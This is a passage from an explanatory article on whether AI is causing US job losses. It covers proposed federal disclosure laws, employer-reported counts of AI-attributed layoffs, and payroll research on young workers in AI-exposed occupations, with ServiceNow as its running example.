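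The missing ticks could mean that companies exaggerate AI's role to investors or understate it on an official form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut introduced its own disclosure rule for layoff notices in October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether employers there will answer differently.

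No U.S. federal law requires companies to report job losses caused by AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require this on 5 November 2025, and the Senate sent it to its labour committee, according to Congress's official record of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). House members introduced a version in June 2026. Both bills were still pending in early December, and they will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

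The Senate bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs caused by AI and on positions left unfilled because of it, MeriTalk reported. The requirement to report unfilled positions would matter most for ServiceNow. McDermott could tell a journalist that AI had allowed the company to avoid 6,000 hires without explaining the number, but the company might have to work out which jobs those were to report them to the Labor Department. It would still decide for itself which layoffs and unfilled positions to attribute to AI.

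A second bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff and add questions about AI to federal surveys. A Senate subcommittee discussed it on 29 July, the day ServiceNow confirmed its second round of layoffs. Carol Rogers, who directs a business research centre in Indiana, asked the senators for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The bill's "a factor" is much broader than California's "wholly or substantially", so the same layoff could count as AI-related under the federal bill but not under the state law.

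### Counting the cuts that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It does not check whether the reason is true, and some announced cuts never happen.

Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Those cuts made up 28 per cent of November's total. AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a month, so the jump mainly reflects which companies happened to announce cuts. Consumer-goods makers and insurers accounted for much of it. One of them, Procter & Gamble, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by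 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, so some of the announced losses may be years away.

| US job cuts announced, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| **Total** | **1,170,821** | **692,510** |
| Share blamed on AI | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Cuts blamed on AI rose by 160 per cent, while cuts for all other reasons fell by half, so part of AI's larger share comes from the smaller total. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that government job cuts fell by 92 per cent, and this accounts for more than half of the drop in the total. But employers also give AI as a reason far more often now, blaming it for nearly 88,000 more cuts than before.

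Companies may cite AI as a reason for layoffs more often because AI has improved and they use it more, or because citing it has become acceptable. The November announcements are slightly better evidence for the first explanation than announcements by software companies. An insurer or a soap maker does not sell AI agents, so blaming them for layoffs does not promote its own products, although it still has investors to please.

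Whether ServiceNow's layoffs count towards the national total attributed to AI depends on which of the company's statements one uses. Even 900 layoffs would be only 0.6 per cent of the cuts blamed on AI in 2026, so including them hardly changes that total. The total is also little help in explaining ServiceNow's layoffs, because it is based only on the reasons employers give.

### What payroll records show

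Economists can look at whom companies employ instead of relying on employers' explanations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compares how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

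They found no sign of widespread job losses. Even in the most exposed group of occupations, employment grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent overall. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employed 19 per cent fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

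The gap came from companies hiring fewer young people. Young people in the jobs most exposed to AI also became less likely to leave or lose them, and that likelihood fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. If companies were replacing existing staff with AI, one would expect the reverse.

The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, doubts that AI is responsible. Its *Looking for the Ladder* responded to the 2025 version of the research, which had reported a 16 per cent relative decline. The paper argued that the most plausible cause was the steep rise in interest rates that began in 2022. When borrowing becomes expensive, companies postpone hiring, and people looking for their first job suffer most.

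The 2026 version tested that idea and found two results that count against interest rates as the main explanation. In the main sample, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

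A stronger objection concerns education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9.1 points. When they adjusted for education, interest rates and remote work together, it was 8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for graduates removes part of the real effect. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT appeared. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) calls its findings descriptive and states that the researchers cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

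If AI is the cause, the pattern in the payroll records matches the jobs ServiceNow says it did not fill better than the jobs it cut. The San Diego list from June included many directors, senior managers and staff engineers, and the payroll records show no comparable gap for experienced workers. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other research that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among Californian graduates in AI-exposed jobs, a group that probably includes many ServiceNow employees.

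Studies of this kind cannot establish why one company laid people off, because they compare averages across thousands of employers and any single company can differ from the average. AI could have reduced the hiring of young programmers everywhere while ServiceNow dismissed senior engineers to save money. AI could also have had little effect nationally but a large one at ServiceNow, which builds AI agents and uses them every day.

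Data on individual employers would help answer the question. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told the Senate subcommittee that the government should link companies' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with those that don't. Even so, firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways that affect jobs. In 2026, for example, ServiceNow was also absorbing several acquisitions and had promised investors higher margins.
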